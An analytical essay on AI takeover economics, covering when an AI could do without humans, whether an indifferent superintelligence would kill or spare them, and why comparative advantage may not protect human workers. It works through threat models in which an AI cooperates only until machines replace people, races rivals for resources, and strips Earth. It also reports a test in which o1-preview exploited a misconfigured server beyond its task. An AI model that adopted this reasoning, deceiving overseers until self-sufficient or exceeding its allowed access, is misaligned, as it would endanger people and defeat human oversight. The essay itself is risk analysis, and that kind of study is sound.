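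In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson orders five scenarios from conservative to radical. Manufacturers first place some atoms precisely, then build general-purpose plants, then put small automated plants in or near homes. Next the plants become so cheap that they mostly sit idle, and finally a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Even when automation and local production remove most labour and transport costs, someone still has to pay for energy, inputs, waste disposal and design. He thinks the radical scenarios are less likely, but accepts that self-copying plants could give a sudden and destabilising advantage to the first company or army to have them.

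### Yudkowsky's answer

In a November 2008 debate, Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in *Total Nano Domination* that a nanofactory could produce what it would otherwise need from suppliers. A firm that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and can do little to improve them or make them cheaper. A machine that builds with atoms can use the matter around it for spare parts, and if it can make solar cells, it can power itself. Its owners could use each improvement to make the next one without waiting for suppliers.

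Yudkowsky imagines sending a modern computer back to 1950. The recipient probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because the computer industry depends on chip factories that didn't exist yet. Someone who received a nanofactory and a library of designs might be able to, because the nanofactory could build more of itself. If the recipient failed, it would be because he couldn't design and use new products fast enough.

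He doesn't expect this ability to arrive all at once. *Total Nano Domination* explains that a machine might make 25, 50 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside, so rival countries could approach full self-copying together. He also thinks design would remain hard after manufacturing became easy. Programmers can control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. He found Drexler's technical work suitably cautious, except that it assumes broken components always fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

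Yudkowsky thinks software could meet the remaining need for many minds. Uploaded researchers running ten thousand times faster than a human brain could do about a year's work in an hour. A group with such researchers and a nanofactory could do its own research and manufacturing without outside help.

Hanson replied that automation need not make production local, because fully automated factories could still specialise and send parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that most computers do hard calculations on their own processors, although sending data to distant specialised machines costs almost nothing. Hanson thought that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew whether future conditions would make them more local or less. Neither gave a figure for how much a factory would lose by making everything itself.

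Yudkowsky also asked what an unfriendly AI would do if it alone had nanotechnology and could get 10 units of what it wanted by trading or 1,000 by taking over the universe. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly". Taking over is the obvious choice with those payoffs, but Yudkowsky simply assumed them.

### A division of labour without humans

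Hanson makes a good case that no single machine is likely to make everything efficiently, so production needs many specialists. But those specialists don't have to be human. An AI could run millions of copies of itself and train them for different jobs. Each copy might depend on the others, as a surgeon depends on farmers, while the copies together depended on nobody else.

Research on self-copying industry mostly considers groups of machines that copy themselves together. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, but that whole sets of factories will, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The NASA team noted that the world economy already makes all its own machines, but they didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

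Hanson's argument bears more on when an AI would become self-sufficient than on whether it could. A new AI economy would start out small beside a human economy of billions of people, so it would give up a great deal of wealth by cutting itself off and would do better to keep trading while it grew. Hanson accepts that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, and doubts only that anyone would find it worth the cost. An AI might accept that cost for security if its suppliers could cut it off. Whether it kept buying human work afterwards would depend on what that work was worth to it.

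### How much AI needs people now

Today's AI is nowhere near self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep the present AI population running. She would like someone to work out the number properly and track how it changes.

Many of these people work on chips. Some AI companies design their own chips, but Cotra says they rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them and already strain its capacity. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong when it doesn't have them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this knowledge because it would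 be profitable, and thinks capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment.

A chip factory also can't build another chip factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the argument that this is why production lines cost more with each generation, and that a nanotechnology plant would avoid the problem because it could make its own equipment. For now, AI's growth increases demand on existing factories. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, AI chip production is roughly doubling every year.

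Power stations also depend on people to build and repair them. Cotra points out that an AI that knew how to run them with robots might still be in trouble if all humans suddenly died, because it might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed.

Companies have made thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but so far they aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because of their software. Lee puts more weight on their hardware, because no robot hand matches a human one and a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week can't replace a person who can work for thirty years. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't, even though they worked well and needed no technical breakthrough.

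Cotra expects AI to become independent of people in research before production. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says AI reaches adequacy in an industry when it can produce anything at all without people, parity when losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. She thought AI agents left alone to do AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. At the time, no major industry could produce anything without people.

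At bare adequacy, an AI could survive without humans but would produce far less, so it would still have a strong reason to keep them working. That reason would weaken as the AI improved and disappear at supremacy.

### How long closing the loop might take

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

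Forethought estimates how fast an automated industry could grow once AI could direct machines as well as people can. US manufacturing's annual output is worth about half of its physical capital, so putting all of that output into new capital would double the stock in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under better management might double it in a year or less. In a second estimate, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories lengthens that to about a year. Forethought calls its work a rough research note. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

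Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about 13 years, but if the pace doubled after every three doublings, it would take less than six. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million cheap, reliable robots. So his disagreement with Forethought about how fast robots would multiply seems smaller than his disagreement with Cotra about when the first good enough robot will exist.

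Very small machines could make all of this much faster. Forethought suggests that machines could double in number every few days or weeks at the fastest, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots by directing people and machines in biology laboratories until it had small self-copying devices. Drexler wrote in 2006 that researchers could already design and make new proteins in weeks, and that proteins could serve as construction machinery. In comments on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to how much such stories assume. The AI would have to know how to turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry stronger than everyone else's combined, having done nothing else in the outside world. Cotra accepts that this route is uncertain but doesn't think anyone can show that its probability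 is very low.

### What dependence buys humans

Cotra notes that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, but it might not need most people alive. Even if it needed 80 million workers, they would be only about 1 percent of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and builders, and the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, so the AI might need far more people than that. The number would still shrink as automation spread. Cotra warns that once AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on a few who were coerced or willing to help.

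The prisoner's dilemma between equals shows how a reason to cooperate can disappear. Suppose an AI that needs humans has the same payoffs as one of those equals, and that humans stop working for it if it takes advantage of them. Suppose also that before each new round, machines become ready to replace the humans with probability *p*, after which the AI gets 3 in every round whatever the humans do. If the AI takes advantage of the humans, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round until the machines are ready. Cooperating is at least as good for the AI only if its discount factor multiplied by (1 − *p*) is at least one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, it cooperates until *p* rises above about 0.44. Even a perfectly patient AI would stop cooperating once *p* passed one half.

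This assumes that humans couldn't delay the machines by refusing to work. If humans were building the machines, the AI would have much more to lose by breaking the deal early, and it might behave perfectly until the last machine was running. Its good behaviour up to then would be poor evidence of what it would do next.

The AI would also have a reason to bring that day forward. For each round sooner that the machines arrived, it would get 3 instead of 2, and humans would have less time to cut off its supplies. It might not need to do much, because people already have strong reasons to automate. 80,000 Hours calculates that a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology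 was ready.

People could try to stay necessary by keeping control of a few vital parts. In the 2008 debate, Hanson hoped that firms with powerful new technology would let themselves become dependent on one another because they expected other firms to do the same. But an AI could stockpile the parts it couldn't make. A 100-ton factory that made 95 percent of itself would need 5 tons of imports for each copy, so 500 tons would be enough for a hundred copies. While building them, the AI could learn to make the remaining parts.

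Cotra suggests that people could watch for AIs taking steps towards self-sufficiency, since an AI planning a takeover would need those steps. They may be hard to recognise, because a robot factory that an AI wants for its independence could look exactly like one that its owners want for profit.

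## What would such an agent gain by harming humans, and what would sparing them cost it?

An AI that no longer needed human workers would have one less reason to spare people, but that alone wouldn't give it a reason to kill them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the resources they live on. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

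### How indifference could kill

The first gain Soares describes is energy, which an AI could get by burning plants and animals as fuel. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy would let the AI think and build a little sooner, so its probes could reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

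The AI could also kill everyone indirectly by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would cause Earth to freeze.

Soares argues that an AI could take the energy and matter on Earth's surface as well as the far larger amounts in the Sun and the asteroids, so those larger amounts don't give it a reason to leave Earth alone, as people often suggest. Its decision would depend on whether the biosphere yields more energy than the AI would use to get it. He adds that people leave cows whole partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow.

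Soares also thinks humans could be dangerous to a superintelligence. They might be no match for it themselves, but people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than making every factory safe against whatever they built next, or monitoring people who were trying to avoid it. *The Problem*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, says an AI would need no grudge against humans to remove them if they got in its way, just as it would need none to remove a wall.

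### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the point about taking both into a theorem. Its model universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce them, and having more resources never takes away an option. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

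A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in, plus something extra, as a solar panel produces more energy than was used to make it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region. If a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores higher than the best total the agent could get without taking anything from the region, then every optimal plan takes something from it. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the scores of the region's best and worst states.

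The paper's example is a universe of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere to get a unit of energy, which leaves that bit permanently scrambled, and it can use a unit of energy to flip another bit. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. It also changes the regions it does care about, by flipping or burning their 0s.

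The theorem proves less about humans than this example suggests, because it implies only that the agent takes something from their region. The agent could do that by building one solar farm in a desert, or even by trading with the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it would trade as long as trade brought in more resources than force. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and stands outside the world it acts on. In their model, regions affect one another only through the resources the agent gets from them, and other agents matter only as things whose behaviour it can predict. Since the agent scores only the final state, it has no reason to hurry. So the model shows that any useful gain decides what the agent does when nothing counts against it, but it doesn't show how large the gain from stripping Earth would be.

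According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter, which agrees with Soares's factor of ten. Over all of Earth's land, that living matter would yield about 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly 40 millionths of a second. That energy might be worth taking for an AI that still had all its machines on Earth, but it would add almost nothing to the supply of one with collectors around the Sun. Human bodies would be worth even less, since together they weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a tenth of a trillionth of Earth's mass.

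### The price of daylight

The AI would give up more in sunlight than in living matter, because it would forgo the sunlight for as long as it spared the planet. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* at distance *a*, so it catches *R*²/(4*a*²) of the light. Yudkowsky notes that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.

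That figure assumes a gap in the collectors that always faces Earth. But Earth moves by its own width every seven minutes, so a fixed hole would soon stop lining up with it. To keep Earth lit all year, a fixed gap would have to be a band around the Sun. The band would let through a fraction of the sunlight equal to Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, or about 4 parts in 100,000. The same fraction of Arnault's money is about $7 million.

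The AI would give up less sunlight if the gap moved with Earth. Separate collectors could each turn edge-on to the Sun while they crossed the line between the Sun and Earth, then turn back to face it. A solid shell would also work if it rotated once a year, in step with Earth. The AI would need to leave the whole band open only if its collectors could neither turn nor steer. It would also have to maintain a moving gap, because dead collectors could drift across it and block some of Earth's sunlight.

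Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point. It is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so collectors much closer to the Sun than Earth is would have to leave a wider gap to avoid dimming the daylight. At Mercury's distance, even a gap that moved with Earth would let through about 14 parts in a million of the Sun's light. The AI could instead close the gap and use some of the collected power to light Earth artificially. It would then give up Earth's own share of sunlight plus whatever energy it lost in conversion.

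Keeping people alive without keeping Earth as it is would take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts. That is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be about a thirtieth of a cent. This figure leaves out growing food, housing people and disposing of their waste, but those could take thousands of times as much energy and the total would still be less than the sunlight that reaches Earth.

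This matters only if some AI wants nearly all the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky expects that one will. He argues that developers whose AI settled for a solar panel in the woods would build a more ambitious one, and that a lazy AI might build a hard-working assistant. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a badly configured server, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This is some evidence that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent, but an AI can be persistent at a task without wanting unlimited energy. His more convincing argument is that an AI with a hundred different wants would seek nearly all the sunlight if just one of them, such as calculating pi, always benefited a little from more energy.

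### The price of delay

Christiano thinks that arguments about solar collectors overlook the larger loss to an AI that spares humans, which is delay. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He expects the by-products of rapid industry to ruin Earth's climate well before a Dyson sphere becomes the problem, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to slow down. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, though he thinks people who expect progress as fast as Soares does should expect a delay of hours or days.

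Fast industrial growth would heat the planet, because factories turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts. Twelve doublings would raise that to more than half the power Earth absorbs from sunlight, and an industry that doubled every week would reach that level in twelve weeks. If the energy came from fusion or from collectors in space, the extra heat would warm the surface by more than 30°C.

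To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to move its growth into space while its industry was still small. Suppose this left it with a sixteenth of the factories it would otherwise have had. It would be four doublings behind, a delay of four weeks if industry doubles every week and four years if it doubles every year.

An AI that plans to settle other galaxies would lose very little by waiting a month. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, even a probe moving at almost the speed of light can never reach a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit one light year closer. A small reduction in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that proportion, so in a year the AI would lose roughly 3 parts in 16 billion of everything it could ever reach. In a month it would lose about 16 parts in a trillion, which is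 within Christiano's range.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | a thirtieth of a cent |
| Daylight through a gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Daylight through a gap along the whole orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | $7 million |
| One month's delay | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of all reachable resources | $2.70 |
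| One year's delay | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all reachable resources | $32 |

Leaving humans their daylight looks like a bigger sacrifice than delaying expansion only because the daylight is measured here as a share of one star's output. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how humanity might survive without power, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. If each has 100 billion stars, an AI that expected to use them all would lose almost nothing by giving up the whole Sun, except to the extent that this slowed its expansion. An AI that meant to stay in the solar system would care much more about the daylight.

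Greenblatt's later estimates are close to Christiano's. Writing for Redwood Research, he thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people only as uploads might require about a trillionth.

These estimates depend on an extremely patient AI. Greenblatt allows that an impatient one might lose much more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month, and it wouldn't have to be very impatient. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a month's delay loses about 0.4 percent of the total, or over $700 million on Arnault's scale. Even with a factor of 0.99999, a month's delay loses nearly a millionth, about 50,000 times the loss in galaxies. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible, no matter when it gets them, has no such impatience. Greenblatt adds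 that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a slow takeover and be more willing to make deals with humans.

### The price of guarding humans

Soares's worry about a second superintelligence doesn't depend on how much energy humans use. Shulman replies in the same comment thread that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the energy needed wouldn't be large compared with what the human body uses. The guards could also run the humans' housing and machinery, and they would need only the defences that the AI's machines already had elsewhere.

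A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a guard could run on the same amount, five guards would use as much power as the whole body of the person they were watching. A thousand guards for each of 8 billion people would still use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

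Even so, a small remaining risk could matter more than the resources spent on guarding humans. Suppose the guards left a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would build a rival and that the rival would take half of everything. The expected loss would be half a billionth of everything, more than twice the loss from a year's delay. The danger of a rival is therefore a better reason to kill humans than the energy in their bodies or forests. But the AI could reduce the risk further without killing anyone, for example by not letting people have chip factories, though it would not then be treating them well.

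### Why a small cost isn't a reason to pay it

Arnault could give $77 to a stranger without noticing, but he has no reason to unless it gets him something he wants. He also couldn't buy everything that costs $77, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. Similarly, an agent with vast resources could keep humans alive, but that doesn't explain why it would choose to do so over other uses of the same resources.

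Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one reader's estimate, so it would have been right to guess that such a rich man would spare something for the needy. But Arnault chose causes that he cared about for some reason, and Yudkowsky argues that this caring explains his giving far better than his wealth does. An indifferent AI would use resources to keep humans alive only if doing so served another of its goals.

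Another reader pointed out that humans would be asking to keep what they already have, not for a gift. Most people see a difference between refusing a stranger $77 and robbing him of it. That difference would matter to an indifferent AI only if taking from humans left the AI worse off. A third reader argued that it would, since people would fight back and other AIs might come to fear an agent that took humans apart for materials it could find elsewhere. Christiano estimated that even an easy war would have to use up less than a billionth of the AI's resources to be worth fighting for the gain.

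Because the AI would lose so little by sparing humans, even a weak reason to spare them could be enough. An expected gain of a billionth of everything it will ever own would be about five times what it would lose from a year's delay, and more than sixty times what it would lose from a month's. If it had to give up one percent instead, the same gain would be far too small. But Christiano notes that even a slight preference for humans to die would outweigh the resources gained by killing them, and an AI might, for instance, want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

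A small share of the AI's wealth can still be a large amount. One reader of Redwood Research's notes observed that a billionth of the reachable universe is at least a galaxy. Even a month's delay would lose the AI about 6 billion stars. The reader compared the AI to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cared enough to give up a small share of its wealth, however much that share could buy. The reader's point still holds for an indifferent AI. If it values each additional star as much as the last, it will give up 6 billion stars only for something it values more.

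### When the AI isn't yet secure

So far we have considered what an AI would give up by sparing humans once it has already won. A weaker AI might kill people to make sure it wins. Christiano suggests it might have to carry out threats to make humans back down, or killing them might be the only way to make them harmless. Greenblatt thinks a takeover might kill most people or almost nobody.

One of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that once it had enough robots, a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt answered that killing large numbers of people early would provoke a response and make the outcome less certain, while an AI that had gradually taken control would gain little by killing them later. He added that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless.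 Other readers replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule over, which a self-sufficient AI wouldn't. That weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI that can wait still has less reason to risk a massacre.

An AI with a rival has much more to lose by waiting. Suppose two AIs are the same size and each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, it will be half the size of the other for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Its share of everything falls from a half to a third. That loss, a sixth of the total, is about ten billion times what an AI with no rival would lose by pausing for the same month. If the two went to war, the smaller one might lose everything.

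Christiano thinks competition between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI that moves a few days faster than its rival can get much more of the available resources, even though the extra speed adds almost nothing to the total they get. Each might therefore seize human land and power stations because they are nearby, even if there is far more energy elsewhere. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could get decisively ahead. If he is right, the winner could spare humans and give up very little, though he doesn't expect it to care enough to do so.

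Rivals could avoid most of what they would lose by sparing humans if they agreed to slow down together. If each could check that the other was keeping its word, both would lose the same month, and neither would fall behind. Greenblatt therefore counts a race as fatal only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by sparing humans. But AIs that can make agreements could also agree to divide up Earth and leave humans out. Even a perfectly enforced truce would save people only if at least one of the AIs had a reason to ask for their protection. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that European colonial powers fought one another constantly while they conquered everyone else, and expected competing AIs to work together against humans in the end.

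## Would human work be worth more than human upkeep?

A superintelligence could keep humans alive using so few of its resources that even a small gain might make it worthwhile. The obvious thing for humans to offer is work, but that work would have to be worth more to the AI than their upkeep, meaning the land, energy, materials and attention needed to keep them alive.

Trade could benefit both sides even if the AI did every job better than any human. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 how a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything.

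### Freedonia and Sylvania

A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

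| | Freedonia makes | Hours | Sylvania makes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 26 | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 50 |
| With trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 25 | 45 hotdogs, no buns | 45 |

When they trade, Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the buns and saves the 9 hours it would have spent making the hotdogs. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, and both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

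Freedonia gains one hour from this trade. If it seized Sylvania's land and drove the people off, it would lose that hour, so it would benefit from seizure whenever the land was worth more than that hour plus the effort of seizing it. A harder bargain wouldn't change this much. If Freedonia pushed the price down to 1.5 buns, Sylvania would work 50 hours, the same as without trade, and Freedonia would still gain only 4 hours.

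A war would use up Freedonia's labour only once, but Freedonia would keep the land. Suppose the war took 20 hours of labour. With a discount factor of 0.9 a round, that is equivalent to losing 2 hours in every round, but with a factor of 0.99 it is equivalent to losing only 0.2. The more patient Freedonia is, the more attractive conquest becomes, even though patience makes cooperation between equals easier to sustain.

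Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with the people who lived there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. He compares humans who hope to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to someone who hopes to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

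### When trade stops paying

The hotdog example includes the hours Sylvanians work but not the land that feeds them. It also assumes that their labour will continue to exist and that Freedonia can't turn them or their land into something more productive. An AI with molecular manufacturing could cover their farms with solar panels and turn their towns into processors. It would then compare human work with what machines could do using the same resources, rather than with having no workers at all.

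Freedonia also has a limited number of workers, so saving an hour of their time matters. An AI that needed another hour's work could run another copy of itself. If it left a job to humans, it would save only the resources the copy would have used.

Trade also has to be easy to arrange. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that humans would be hard to fit into production designed for AIs, even where they had a comparative advantage. Those AIs might think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form that people couldn't read. If an AI thought 10,000 times faster than a human, it could do more than a year's worth of human thinking while it waited an hour for a person's answer. It could do other work in the meantime, but anything that depended on the answer would have to wait. Trammell agreed, and added that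 a person who did only a tenth of a job might lower the quality or speed of the whole product.

A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares hiring humans to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Supervising the child and putting up with the result could be more trouble than cooking the meal yourself, even if the child worked for free. Human labour could likewise have negative value to an AI.

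The essay itself points out that Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone. The countries in his example could refuse a bad deal and support themselves. Horses couldn't refuse to work for their owners, and humans couldn't count on being left alone either if an AI could take their land. If the AI did want their labour, it might force them to work instead of paying them, though it would have to leave them able to produce.

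### Why we don't hire ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We don't trade with ants* that they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do many things we would gladly trade for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, spotting smoke inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. We couldn't get most of this work by killing ants, taking their food or otherwise using force.

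Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million would need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to attract them away from foraging for themselves. She calculates from how quickly meat ants strip a carcass that a colony could move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants would be even better value inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers, where people find it hard to work.

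According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return, and they may not have the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. If we could tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", they could keep out of our kitchens and we wouldn't have to poison them. An AI could talk to us, and even an agreement that simple could be useful.

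Grace's argument shows that a weak creature can still have valuable skills. But ants would be worth hiring because they can do things our machines can't do cheaply. Someone with molecular manufacturing could build ant-sized cleaners and would have no use for real ants. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that we will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She adds that AIs might become very powerful before then, leaving humans some niche jobs for a while. Even an AI that had just become self-sufficient might gain by hiring people for those jobs.

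Humans could also offer to move out of the way, which would save the AI the trouble of removing them. We could make that deal with ants in our homes because we are usually happy for them to live in the garden. But humans would have nowhere to go if the AI also wanted the places they could move to.

### What happened to horses

Horses were once as hard to replace as human workers seem now. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how they stayed in work through centuries of new technology. A horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart, which might have left most cart horses without work, but cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But trains also needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations,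 and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Then the internal combustion engine arrived. It could eventually do nearly everything horses did, and their numbers collapsed. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that the same might happen to human workers. It hasn't so far, but horses had also worked for centuries before engines replaced them.

The essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles to plough an acre and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can carry another 10 ton-miles. But if the farmer earns less from that freight than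 the horse costs to keep, the farm does better without the horse.

Cheaper feed didn't keep horses in work. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that every horse could have kept a job at some wage, but one too low to pay for its feed. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes that economists' usual reassurance, that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new kinds of work, would have applied just as well to horses.

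Most horses that lost their jobs weren't slaughtered, at least at first. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly out of fondness. An AI that was indifferent to humans wouldn't have that reason to keep them.

### How humans differ from horses

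The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect humans to do better than horses did. He thinks engines were about equally superior to horses at every task, while AIs will be far better than humans at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which would leave more room for each side to specialise. Humans, unlike horses, can also use new technology, as farmers do when they drive tractors. Finally, humans own the AIs and will spend much of the wealth the AIs produce on things that other humans make.

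In the tractor example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at haulage. The horse can specialise in ploughing, where it is less far behind, but its work can still be worth less than its upkeep. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if AI made what they produced cheap enough.

Better tools would help humans only if the AI gave humans those tools. It could instead give them to a copy of itself, or use the materials to make a machine that needed no operator. Trammell describes how this could lower wages in an ordinary economy. If technology improves machines that work alone much faster than it improves tools for people, owners move their investment out of tools, and workers produce less because they have less equipment.

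Tabarrok's point about ownership doesn't apply to an AI that owns itself, because the AI would choose what to buy. An AI that cared only about pi wouldn't spend its wealth on restaurant meals. Imas told Patel that he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans, though it might want something else that only a human could provide.

Even if humans own the AIs, wages could fall too low to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) gives about a one in three chance of this within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. It doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could live on investments, welfare or charity. A self-sufficient AI could take the investments and would have no need to provide welfare.

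### The case from scarce computing power

The strongest economic case for human work is that even a very capable AI has limited computing power. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib compares AI to a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything but still has the apprentice wind bobbins, which leaves the master free to weave. An AI might likewise leave some jobs to people because it has better uses for its processors.

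*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn in an economy where computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines they control. Suppose a job takes *α* units of computing power, and each unit could produce *A* dollars' worth of output an hour elsewhere. An employer won't pay a person more than *αA* an hour, because computers could do the job for that amount. If *α* is 5 and *A* is $2, the wage can't exceed $10 an hour. But the wage stays above zero as long as computing power has other valuable uses, because a person who does the job frees some of it for them.

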